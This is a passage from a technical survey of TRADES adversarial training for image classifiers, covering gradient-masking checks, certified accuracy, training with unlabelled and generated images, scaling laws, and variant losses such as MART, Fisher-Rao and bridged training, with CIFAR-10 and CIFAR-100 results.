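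Later work has adopted the diagnosis more than tested it. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites the finding and includes the FOSC in a tool that screens networks before running attacks that need more compute, but it does not repeat the TRADES runs. Talluri reports that the tool was right about gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. This figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the tool missed, which matters more for a screening test.

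### Certified accuracy

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within some radius changes the prediction. TRADES doesn't provide certificates on its own, but it can be combined with randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and predicts the class by majority vote. The size of the majority is used to calculate a Euclidean radius within which, with high statistical confidence, the prediction stays the same.

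*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) reports 62.6% certified accuracy and 78.8% natural accuracy for this combination on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. The best earlier method in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues had 60.8% certified and 82.1% natural accuracy, so certified accuracy rose by 1.8 points while natural accuracy fell by 3.3. The 62.6% figure is not comparable with the 53% under AutoAttack, because the budget is a quarter as large and the smoothed classifier is a different model.

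Larger per-pixel budgets are hard to certify because the certificate bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by 2/255, the Euclidean length of the change is √3072 × 2/255 = 0.43. At 8/255 it is 1.74, and the noise needed to cover that distance hides much of the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that for a broad family of noise distributions, the largest per-pixel budget that smoothing can certify shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit is one-seventh as large.

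### A checking procedure

For a TRADES network, the following checks catch the known problems at moderate cost.

1. During training, run PGD-10 and a short Square Attack on the same 500 held-out training images every ten epochs. With 1,000 queries per image, this adds about 4% to the number of passes on CIFAR. If Square Attack leaves the lower accuracy, look more closely, and treat a gap of 8 points as a failed run.
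2. Choose the epoch to keep from those that pass this check, since the highest PGD score may belong to a masked one.
3. Run PGD with steps of ε/4 and 2ε on the chosen network. If the large steps do clearly better, the gradients are probably misleading.
4. Raise ε to 0.5 on the 0–1 scale. The attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100. A higher result means that the attack is failing.
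5. Run the full AutoAttack on the test set and record the result of each part as well as the total. If Square Attack breaks many images that both APGD attacks leave intact, suspect masking, even if the total looks reasonable.
6. Repeat the training with at least three seeds and report each result. If one fails, raise β or the batch size, lower the learning rate or add the noise remedy, then start again from the first check.

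## Adding unlabelled and generated images

Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. For TRADES, Dong and colleagues measured a gap of 48 points. More training images should narrow the gap, but labelling them is expensive. TRADES can avoid most of that cost because its KL term compares two of the network's predictions and doesn't use the true class. Unlabelled images can therefore be used directly in the KL term, and also in the cross-entropy term if another network predicts their labels.

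### Why stability needs no labels

Boundary error depends on the label because it counts only images the classifier gets right. Step 3 in the proof of Theorem 3.1 drops this condition, so the penalty does not depend on the label.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used the same step to bound robust error when only n images have labels. For two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

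$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\le \Pr\big[\exists x':\ f(x')\neq f(x)\big]+\hat R_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here f(x) is the predicted class, R̂<sub>nat</sub> is the error on the labelled images, and Rad measures how well the available classifiers can fit random labels. Only the first term involves perturbations, and it can be estimated from unlabelled images. With 50,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. But large networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so Rad is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to show how much unlabelled images help.

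Schmidt and colleagues introduced a simple example in 2018 that illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose each data point has 10,000 coordinates, and each coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6.5. A classifier whose weights are one labelled point multiplied by its label gets only about 1% of new points wrong, because the noise in the 10,000 weights mostly cancels out. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by 0.25 raises the error to about 77%, since the shifts can all follow the noise in the weights. Using the average of ten such products as the weights reduces the noise enough to lower the error under this attack to about 0.01%.

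Nine of those ten labels are unnecessary. The classifier built from one point can label the other nine, with a 99% chance of getting each one right. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato et al., 2019) independently proved that this procedure needs only a constant factor more points than learning from true labels.

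### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues call their version for neural networks robust self-training. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network, without attacks, on the 50,000 labelled images. Theirs reached 96.0% natural accuracy.
2. Collect unlabelled images. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues removed near-copies of the test images from this collection and trained a selection network to tell the ten classes from everything else. They kept the 50,000 images per class that it rated most confidently, or 500,000 in all.
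3. Label the new images with the network from step 1. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with the full TRADES loss at β = 6. Original images make up half of each batch, so each one counts ten times as much as an added image.

An ordinary network assigns the pseudo-labels because it is more accurate on unaltered images than a robust one. The table compares the result with three alternatives, using a PGD attack that Carmon and colleagues tuned against their own model.

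| | Network | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, released by Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, retrained with early stopping | WRN-28-10 | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| Unlabelled images in the KL term only | WRN-28-10 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

On the same network, robust self-training adds 5.2 points of natural accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy. Part of this gain may come from weight decay, which was 5×10⁻⁴ for the self-trained network and 2×10⁻⁴ for the retrained baseline. Pang and colleagues used the higher value without extra images and reached 53.80% under AutoAttack on the larger WRN-34-10. RobustBench lists the self-trained network at 59.53%, so a lead of 5.7 points remains.

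Using unlabelled images only in the KL term (third row of the table) gains surprisingly little, even though it is the most direct application of the theory. This is perhaps because the KL term stabilises wrong predictions as readily as right ones. Low confidence also reduces the penalty, so it could be another reason, but when Carmon and colleagues penalised undecided predictions on a smaller network, accuracy under attack fell from 53.6% to as little as 15.4%.

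Pseudo-labels are almost as good as true labels. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, includes about 531,000 extra images with true labels, so Carmon and colleagues could compare the two. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels.

The 500,000 extra images also prevented robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, whereas AutoAugment, which aggressively alters the existing images, did not. About half of the gain in robust accuracy came from the first 100,000 images, although Carmon and colleagues did not retune training for each number of images.

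### The parallel experiments

To test training with few labels, Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated another 32,000 training images as unlabelled. Under a 20-step attack, the best method using only the labelled images reached 32.5% accuracy. Adding the KL term on unlabelled images, with the natural prediction detached, raised this by 12.9 points. Combining the KL term with PGD training on pseudo-labels brought it to 54.1%, and true labels for all the images would have added only another 1.4 points. The KL term alone therefore helped much more than in the experiment by Carmon and colleagues, where all 50,000 labels were available.

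Wrong pseudo-labels do less harm than one might expect. When Uesato and colleagues replaced half of the labels on the added images with random wrong ones, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. They suggest that the added images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions stable, and that the exact label matters less for this.

Zhai and colleagues used the network's current top prediction as the label, updating it at every step. With 10,000 labels and the other 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images unlabelled, accuracy under a seven-step attack rose from 37.48% to 42.48%. With 5,000 labels it reached 33.54%, about 20 points below what Uesato and colleagues achieved with fewer labels and a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues fixed their pseudo-labels in advance, which may explain part of this difference, but the two groups also weighted the unlabelled images differently. When Zhai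 and colleagues cut the search for perturbations to one step, robust accuracy fell to about 2%.

Two studies disagree on whether adding less relevant images does harm. Uesato and colleagues also took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, filtering them by search keyword and by the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered natural accuracy from 85.85% to 78.34% and robust accuracy from 53.35% to 48.99%, which they attribute to less relevant images. Carmon and colleagues found that even 500,000 random images, few of which showed any of the ten classes, left their results roughly unchanged. The groups used different losses, networks and batches, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

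Which method looks better depends on the attack. The best network of Uesato and colleagues scored 63.65% under a 20-step attack, slightly above the 63.1% of Carmon and colleagues. On RobustBench, however, it is listed at 56.03%, 3.5 points below the network of Carmon and colleagues.

### Generated images

A generative model that learns only from the 50,000 training images can supply new images that resemble them. Diffusion models, the most successful kind here, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. The generated images fill in the space between the training images, where the network also needs stable predictions, although they add no new photographs.

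*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) added one million generated images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) added 100 million. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) switched to a newer diffusion model with more realistic output. The table gives natural accuracy followed by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most figures come from RobustBench, using its best known robust accuracy. The WRN-28-10 without extra images is a rerun of the TRADES recipe from *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Gowal et al., 2020).

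| Extra images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.33%, 55.19% | 85.29%, 57.14% |
| Real, unlabelled (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 89.48%, 62.76% | 91.10%, 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 87.33%, 60.73% | 88.54%, 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 87.50%, 63.38% | 88.74%, 66.10% |
| 20 million (WRN-28-10) or 50 million (WRN-70-16), newer generator (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 92.44%, 67.31% | 93.25%, 70.69% |

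Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. Going from one million to 100 million images raised robust accuracy by two to three points and barely changed natural accuracy. The newer generator raised both by four to five points with fewer images. These rows don't fully isolate the effect of the images, because the papers also changed other parts of training. Rebuffi and colleagues, for instance, changed the data augmentation.

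The effect of network size is easier to isolate because each row compares two networks trained in similar ways. With extra images, the larger network's robust accuracy is about three points higher than the smaller one's. An even larger network, WRN-106-16, reached 64.58% with one million generated images, only 0.4 points above the WRN-70-16. Extra images can also make up for a small network. A variant of ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images has 87.35% natural and 58.50% robust accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of the WRN-70-16 trained without extra images, though the ResNet-18 variant is roughly a twentieth of the size.

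### Moving the frontier

Changing β raises either natural or robust accuracy and lowers the other, but extra images can raise both. Adding real images to the WRN-70-16's training data raised its natural accuracy by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7 points, so overall accuracy improves whatever share of inputs is attacked.

Extra data therefore also improves the trade-off itself. The self-trained network of Carmon and colleagues has 89.7% natural accuracy and 63.1% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Without extra images, the WRN-34-10's highest natural accuracy was 88.6% (at β = 1), and its highest robust accuracy was 56.6% (at β = 6). The self-trained network is better on both measures than the WRN-34-10 at either setting. It would also be better than the WRN-34-10 at any β in between, as long as raising β lowers natural accuracy and raises robust accuracy, as it usually does.

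The frontier may not move by the same amount everywhere. Carmon and colleagues kept β at 6 in all their CIFAR-10 experiments, so they measured only one point on the new frontier. The best β may also change with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) later proposed a theoretical explanation for why more data narrows the gap between natural and robust accuracy.

### A scaling law for TRADES

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how robustness changes with more data and larger networks. They followed the training recipe of Wang, Pang and colleagues, with the TRADES loss at β = 5, a ten-step search, label smoothing and weight averaging. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from seven generators. They measured image quality with FID, a distance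 between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero when they match.

They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa}$$

The other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and the last is a floor that doesn't depend on the size of either. The floor is 0.48 with perfect images and 0.56 with images from one of the best generators (FID 1.76). A more complex formula, which also fits the worst generator, gives floors of 0.52 and 0.55, so the benefit of perfect images is uncertain.

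The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. If computation increases a hundredfold and the images are good, the network should become about nine times as large and the dataset about eleven times as large. The network should get a larger share with the worst generator, because additional poor images help less.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice by training a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, using the same amount of computation that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used for a WRN-70-16 with 267 million. The smaller network processed more images during training and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the larger one. In a larger run, a WRN-94-16 trained on 300 million distinct generated images, with one original image for every seven generated, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% natural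 accuracy. The original images contributed little directly, since another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

Progress beyond this point seems to require a huge amount of computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and it covers only one loss, one β and one family of architectures, so robust accuracy could level off at a different value with a better training method.

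### When the attack changes the picture

The attacked test images may be part of what limits robust accuracy. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified, and they often failed to recognise the labelled class too. Their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, assuming they classified all the other attacked images correctly.

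That figure is close to the predicted ceiling, but the agreement may be partly coincidence. The attack was designed to fool the network rather than people, and it would have produced different images against another network. Three researchers are also a very small sample. Even so, the images are evidence that an 8/255 change can alter what a CIFAR-10 image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled class was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human viewers chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

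The same problem can affect training. If a perturbation turns a horse into something that looks like a dog, the KL term still penalises the network for changing its prediction. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training create such images, and a larger β would put more weight on them.

### The current leaders

As of April 2026, the top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking was the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with the 2019 TRADES loss and β = 5. The same network with MeanSparse, an operation added after training, ranked second. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered the figure to 73.10%. The network of Wang, Pang and colleagues ranked fifth with 70.69%, just behind a network with a modified architecture at 71.07%.

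On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader was a WRN-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images. It had 75.22% natural and 42.66% robust accuracy, compared with 60.86% and 30.03% for the WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained without extra images. MeanSparse and MixedNUTS ranked second and third, and a WRN-28-10 that Cui and colleagues trained with their modified KL loss ranked fourth.

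Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture as that last network, with the same number of generated images, so comparing the two networks gives a rare view of what the loss contributes when there is plenty of data.

| WRN-28-10, generated images | TRADES: natural, robust | Modified KL loss: natural, robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 million | 92.44%, 67.31% | 92.16%, 67.73% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 million | 72.58%, 38.77% | 73.85%, 39.18% |

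The modified loss adds about 0.4 points of robust accuracy, compared with the 12 points that separate the TRADES network in the first row from the one without extra images. It is harder to establish how much TRADES itself adds over PGD training at this scale, because RobustBench doesn't list training losses and Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES in every run.

All of these results use 32 × 32 pixel images. Bartoldson and colleagues leave testing whether their scaling law holds for ImageNet's larger images and for other architectures to future work. Diffusion models may also be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images, and reports consistent improvements in adversarial training across several datasets.

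## Modified versions of the loss

The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still uses the 2019 loss, although many papers have proposed improvements. Most address one of four suspected faults: the penalty treats all images alike, the decision boundary ends up further from the data than necessary, KL divergence is a poor way to compare two predictions, or the jump from the natural to the perturbed prediction is too large. In the formulas below, p is the prediction on the natural image, p′ is the prediction on the perturbed image, and y is the true class.

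### Weighting the images: MART and ARoW

TRADES gives every image the same β, whether the network classifies it easily or gets it wrong. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) puts more weight on the difficult ones. Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), with the loss

$$-\ln p'_y-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p'_k\Big)+\beta\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$$

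The search for the perturbed image maximises the cross-entropy, as in PGD training. The first term of the loss is the cross-entropy on that image, and the second penalises a high probability on any one wrong class. The KL term is weighted by 1 − p<sub>y</sub>, so it is strongest when the network gives the true class a low probability on the natural image.

In the earlier example, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and p′ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the first two terms of the MART loss are 0.916 and 0.693. The KL divergence of 0.208 has a weight of only 0.3, so at β = 5 it adds 0.312. Most of the loss comes from these two label terms, which both use the perturbed image. MART has no cross-entropy term for natural images, so natural accuracy is likely to suffer.

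ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, keeps the natural cross-entropy and bases the weight on the perturbed image:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+2\beta\,(1-p'_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$$

When the model misclassifies the perturbed image, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the factor 2(1 − p′<sub>y</sub>) is at least 1 and ARoW never reduces the penalty. Three images show how the two weights differ.

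| Image | p<sub>y</sub> | p′<sub>y</sub> | MART weight | ARoW weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Correct but fragile | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Misclassified | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

MART's KL term doesn't distinguish the fragile image from the stable one, but its label terms do. Both methods put a large weight on misclassified images, which Theorem 3.1 already counts twice. MART's label terms partly offset this by pushing the perturbed prediction towards the true class.

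How MART compares with TRADES depends heavily on the attack. *Bridged Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with three seeds per method. Under a 50-step PGD attack with restarts, MART had a robust accuracy of 53.87% and TRADES had 52.14%. Under AutoAttack, MART had 48.25% and TRADES had 48.90%. MART's natural accuracy was also 4.7 points lower than that of TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods with 500,000 extra images. Under AutoAttack, MART reached 56.69%, and robust self-training with the TRADES loss reached 59.69%.

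MART did better than TRADES at a budget of 16/255 without extra images. Kim and colleagues measured 23.23% for MART, 14.63% for TRADES and 24.24% for PGD training. The ARoW paper reports gains in both natural and robust accuracy over earlier methods.

### Margins larger than necessary: helper-based training

To be robust, a network only needs its decision boundary to lie just beyond the perturbations the attacker is allowed to make. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, argue that adversarial training moves the boundary much further than this in some directions, which lowers natural accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training, adds a third term to the TRADES loss.

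1. Find a perturbation r within the budget, as usual.
2. Ask an ordinarily trained network to classify the perturbed image x + r.
3. Double the perturbation to get a helper image, x + 2r.
4. Add γ times the cross-entropy between the robust network's prediction on the helper image and the class from step 2.

Suppose r changes an image by 8 levels and the ordinary network labels the result "dog" instead of "cat". The KL term still pushes the prediction at 8 levels towards "cat", while the new term pushes the prediction at 16 levels towards "dog". The boundary should then settle between 8 and 16 levels rather than farther out, say at 25. If the ordinary network still labels the changed image "cat", the helper image keeps that label.

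Two WRN-28-10 networks on RobustBench, each trained with one million generated images, allow a rough comparison. The helper-based network has 88.16% natural and 60.97% robust accuracy, while the network of Rebuffi and colleagues has 87.33% and 60.73%. The gain is mostly in natural accuracy, as intended, but the training recipes also differ in other ways.

### Fisher-Rao distance

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it isn't a true distance. Picot and colleagues replace it with the squared Fisher-Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions when Fisher information measures each small step. For softmax outputs it has a simple formula:

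$$d(p,p')=2\arccos\Big(\sum_k\sqrt{p_kp'_k}\Big),\qquad \text{loss}=\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+\lambda\,d(p,p')^2$$

Here λ multiplies the penalty, as β does in TRADES. The formula comes from taking the square root of each probability and multiplying it by 2, which gives the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 2. The Fisher-Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the arc between their points. It can't exceed π, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit.

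For small changes, KL is about half the squared distance. In the worked example, the sum of square roots is 0.945 and d² is 0.441, so half the squared distance is 0.22, close to the KL of 0.208. The gap is larger when an attack succeeds by a wide margin. For p′ = (0.01, 0.89, 0.10), half the squared distance is 1.69 and the KL is 2.68, so the new penalty gives the most extreme images less weight than KL does.

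Picot and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Gaussian classes in two dimensions and a linear classifier. By varying λ in their loss, they reached every optimal trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. TRADES missed a segment of these trade-offs, including the one with the highest mean accuracy. The classifier has only two weights, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks.

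On real images, they trained both losses five times with the same settings.

| | TRADES: natural, AutoAttack | Fisher-Rao: natural, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.27%, 94.27% | 99.22%, 94.44% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.84%, 50.47% | 85.98%, 51.45% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 59.62%, 25.89% | 61.03%, 26.42% |

The CIFAR-10 gain depends on this baseline. In a second comparison in the same paper, TRADES was more robust than the Fisher-Rao network, reaching 52.12% under AutoAttack with 84.79% natural accuracy. The plain TRADES run that Pang and colleagues tuned on the same architecture scored 53.80%, with natural accuracy half a point below the Fisher-Rao network's. With 500,000 extra images, the Fisher-Rao loss led TRADES by 0.3 points, about the size of the spread between runs.

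Picot and colleagues also report a 20% shorter training time and suggest that their loss needs fewer operations. But evaluating either loss takes almost no time compared with running the network. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, computing the natural prediction once per search instead of at every step would save about 20% on its own, and this change also works with plain TRADES.

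The scale of this loss is also worth checking when implementing it. Since KL is about d²/2, a weight of λ = 3 should roughly match β = 6, but Picot and colleagues used λ = 12, which they chose to match the natural accuracy of TRADES. Their code may leave the factor of 2 out of the distance, which would divide the squared distance by four and make λ = 12 roughly equivalent to β = 6.

### KL in both directions: RegMix

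One can also make the penalty symmetric by adding KL(p′‖p) to KL(p‖p′). In the worked example, this gives 0.208 + 0.234 = 0.442. Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, use both directions with unequal weights, but they apply them to a fast training method instead of TRADES. That method penalises the squared difference between two perturbed predictions, one at the random start of the attack and one at its end. Their replacement is

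$$a\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{end}}\|p_{\text{start}})+b\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{start}}\|p_{\text{end}})+c\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{end}}\|p)$$

Liu and Ojha add the last term in the full version to bring in the natural prediction. They describe the starting prediction as the target in the first term, which is the reverse of the formula's usual reading, so the order needs checking in code.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.51% with the squared difference to 49.73% with the first two terms and 49.86% with all three. Natural accuracy fell from 81.58% to 80.08%. The three weights were 50, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10 but 1,200, 700 and 700 on CIFAR-100, so they probably need to be tuned again for each new dataset. A gain of 0.35 points is small for that much tuning. Liu and Ojha did not test TRADES, so their results don't show whether a symmetric penalty would improve it.

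### The improved and generalised KL losses

Cui and colleagues build on their decomposition of KL divergence into a weighted squared error between score gaps and a cross-entropy with soft labels. Their improved KL loss (2024) changes the squared error in two ways, and the generalised KL loss, which Cui and colleagues revised in June 2026, keeps both changes and smooths the weights differently. In the notation used for the decomposition, with m<sub>jk</sub> and n<sub>jk</sub> for the natural and perturbed score gaps and a bar for a detached value, the generalised penalty is

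$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{j,k}(q_jq_k)^{\gamma}\,(m_{jk}-n_{jk})^2-\beta\sum_j\overline{p_j}\,\ln p'_j$$

Here q<sub>j</sub> is the average probability that the network gives class j on images whose true class is y. This definition follows the published pseudocode, which also divides the squared error by the sum of its weights. The loss keeps the ordinary cross-entropy on the natural image.

The first change makes the squared error move both predictions instead of only the natural one. Attaching n<sub>jk</sub> adds a gradient on the perturbed scores that is equal and opposite to the one on the natural scores. In the worked example, with the original weights and α = β = 1, the gradient on the true class's perturbed score goes from −0.300 to −0.546. This pulls the perturbed prediction towards the natural one almost twice as strongly, while the pull on the natural scores stays the same.

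The other change is to the weights. Plain KL weights each pair of classes by p<sub>j</sub>p<sub>k</sub>, which causes two problems:

- **Confident predictions get tiny weights.** A prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives the first two classes about a fourteenth of their weight in the worked example. Raising the weights to the power γ = 0.4 makes that about a third.
- **Wrong predictions put weight on the wrong pairs.** If the network predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for an image of class 1, the gap between classes 2 and 3 has a weight of 0.08, as much as any other pair. With class averages of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its weight falls to 0.02 and the two pairs that include the true class come first.

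On CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues added the changes one at a time to a baseline that already included adversarial weight perturbation and a perturbation budget that grew during training.

| Penalty | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decomposed KL, same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error moves both predictions | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Smoother weights as well | 64.15% | 31.70% |
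| Class averages as well | 65.76% | 31.91% |

Smoothing accounts for three quarters of the gain in robust accuracy. Moving both predictions adds only 0.2 points, and class averages mainly help natural accuracy. The size of the natural gain is uncertain because two other tables in the same paper pair the 31.91% robust accuracy with 63.40% natural accuracy, which would make the natural gain over plain KL 0.5 points instead of 2.9.

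The exponent γ also controls the trade-off. At γ = 0, all pairs have equal weight, and the network reaches 67.99% natural and 30.98% robust accuracy, better than plain KL on both. Raising γ to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers natural accuracy by 2.2. This is worthwhile only if the attacker alters more than about 71% of inputs, by the attack-share calculation used for β. Raising γ further to 0.5 lowers both accuracies.

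### Bridged adversarial training

In TRADES, the cross-entropy term increases the true class's lead on the natural image, while the KL term reduces it. Kim and colleagues start from this conflict. They measured both gradients during training and found that the terms pushed the lead in opposite directions from the third epoch to the fortieth. The conflict grows with the perturbation budget because the predictions on the natural and adversarial images differ more.

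This is compatible with the case for helper-based training, which treats margins as too large, because the two papers define margin differently. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli mean the distance from an image to the decision boundary, and Kim and colleagues mean the lead in probability. A network can have a distant boundary and still give its answer only a small lead in probability.

Bridged adversarial training inserts intermediate images on the straight line between the natural image and the perturbed one. With one midpoint, whose prediction is p<sub>mid</sub>, the penalty becomes

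$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{mid}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{mid}}\,\|\,p')\big]$$

The natural prediction now has to match only its nearest neighbour. For two classes, the corresponding surrogate is still an upper bound on robust error, because if the score changes sign between the two ends of the line, it must change sign on at least one segment, and that segment alone contributes at least 1.

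Bridging also weakens the penalty. If the scores in the worked example change linearly along the line, p<sub>mid</sub> is (0.560, 0.334, 0.106). The two divergences are then 0.048 and 0.060, for a total of 0.108, about half of the direct KL. This is because KL is roughly quadratic for small changes, so each half-step contributes about a quarter of the direct KL. The gradient on the natural true-class score also halves, from 0.246 to 0.123. On such images, bridged training at β = 5 behaves much like TRADES at β = 2.5, but Kim and colleagues used β = 5 for both methods.

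Their results give natural accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

| | PGD training | TRADES | Bridged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 85.65%, 50.87% | 82.22%, 48.90% | 84.84%, 52.41% |
| The same with 500,000 unlabelled images | 91.53%, 58.41% | 89.73%, 59.45% | 89.61%, 59.54% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 72.43%, 24.24% | 70.01%, 14.63% | 77.56%, 25.06% |
| The same with 500,000 unlabelled images | 83.36%, 25.54% | 78.20%, 24.96% | 84.07%, 27.70% |
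| MNIST, ε = 0.45 | 11.35%, 11.35% | 99.42%, 0.53% | 97.72%, 76.09% |

At the usual budget, bridged training's 3.5-point lead over TRADES probably overstates its benefit. The TRADES baseline is about three points less robust than the one Gowal and colleagues trained on the same architecture. It also trails PGD training, although TRADES beat PGD training in the three matched comparisons described earlier. Bridged training also searches for adversarial examples with cross-entropy instead of KL, a change that gained TRADES 0.85 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. With the unlabelled images and a longer training schedule, the lead shrinks to 0.09 points.

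The evidence is stronger for large budgets. At 16/255, bridged training had much higher natural accuracy than both alternatives and slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD training. The TRADES network scored 24.52% under PGD-50 but only 14.63% under AutoAttack, a gap that suggests gradient masking. On MNIST at ε = 0.45, PGD training produced a constant classifier and TRADES produced a network with almost no robustness, while the bridged network kept most of its accuracy. A direct test of the midpoint would still need TRADES with the same cross-entropy search and a lower β.

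### Which gains survive a common test

Researchers usually compare a new loss with baselines that they trained less carefully or copied from elsewhere. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained several methods with the same architecture, training budget, optimiser family and data augmentation. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results on WRN-34-10, averaged over three seeds. "Basic" means random crops and flips, and AugMix blends several altered versions of each image.

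| Augmentation | TRADES: natural, AutoAttack | TRADES with weight perturbation | Improved KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.53%, 52.92% | 84.89%, 55.85% | 85.04%, 56.18% |
| Cutout | 85.63%, 53.28% | 85.40%, 56.39% | 82.67%, 55.85% |
| AugMix | 84.06%, 47.71% | 84.64%, 52.37% | 82.85%, 55.38% |

Weight perturbation raises the robust accuracy of TRADES by about three points or more in every row. Cui and colleagues also train improved KL with weight perturbation, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. With basic augmentation, improved KL is 0.33 points more robust, which is within the spread between seeds. With Cutout, it is 0.54 points less robust and its natural accuracy is 2.7 points lower.

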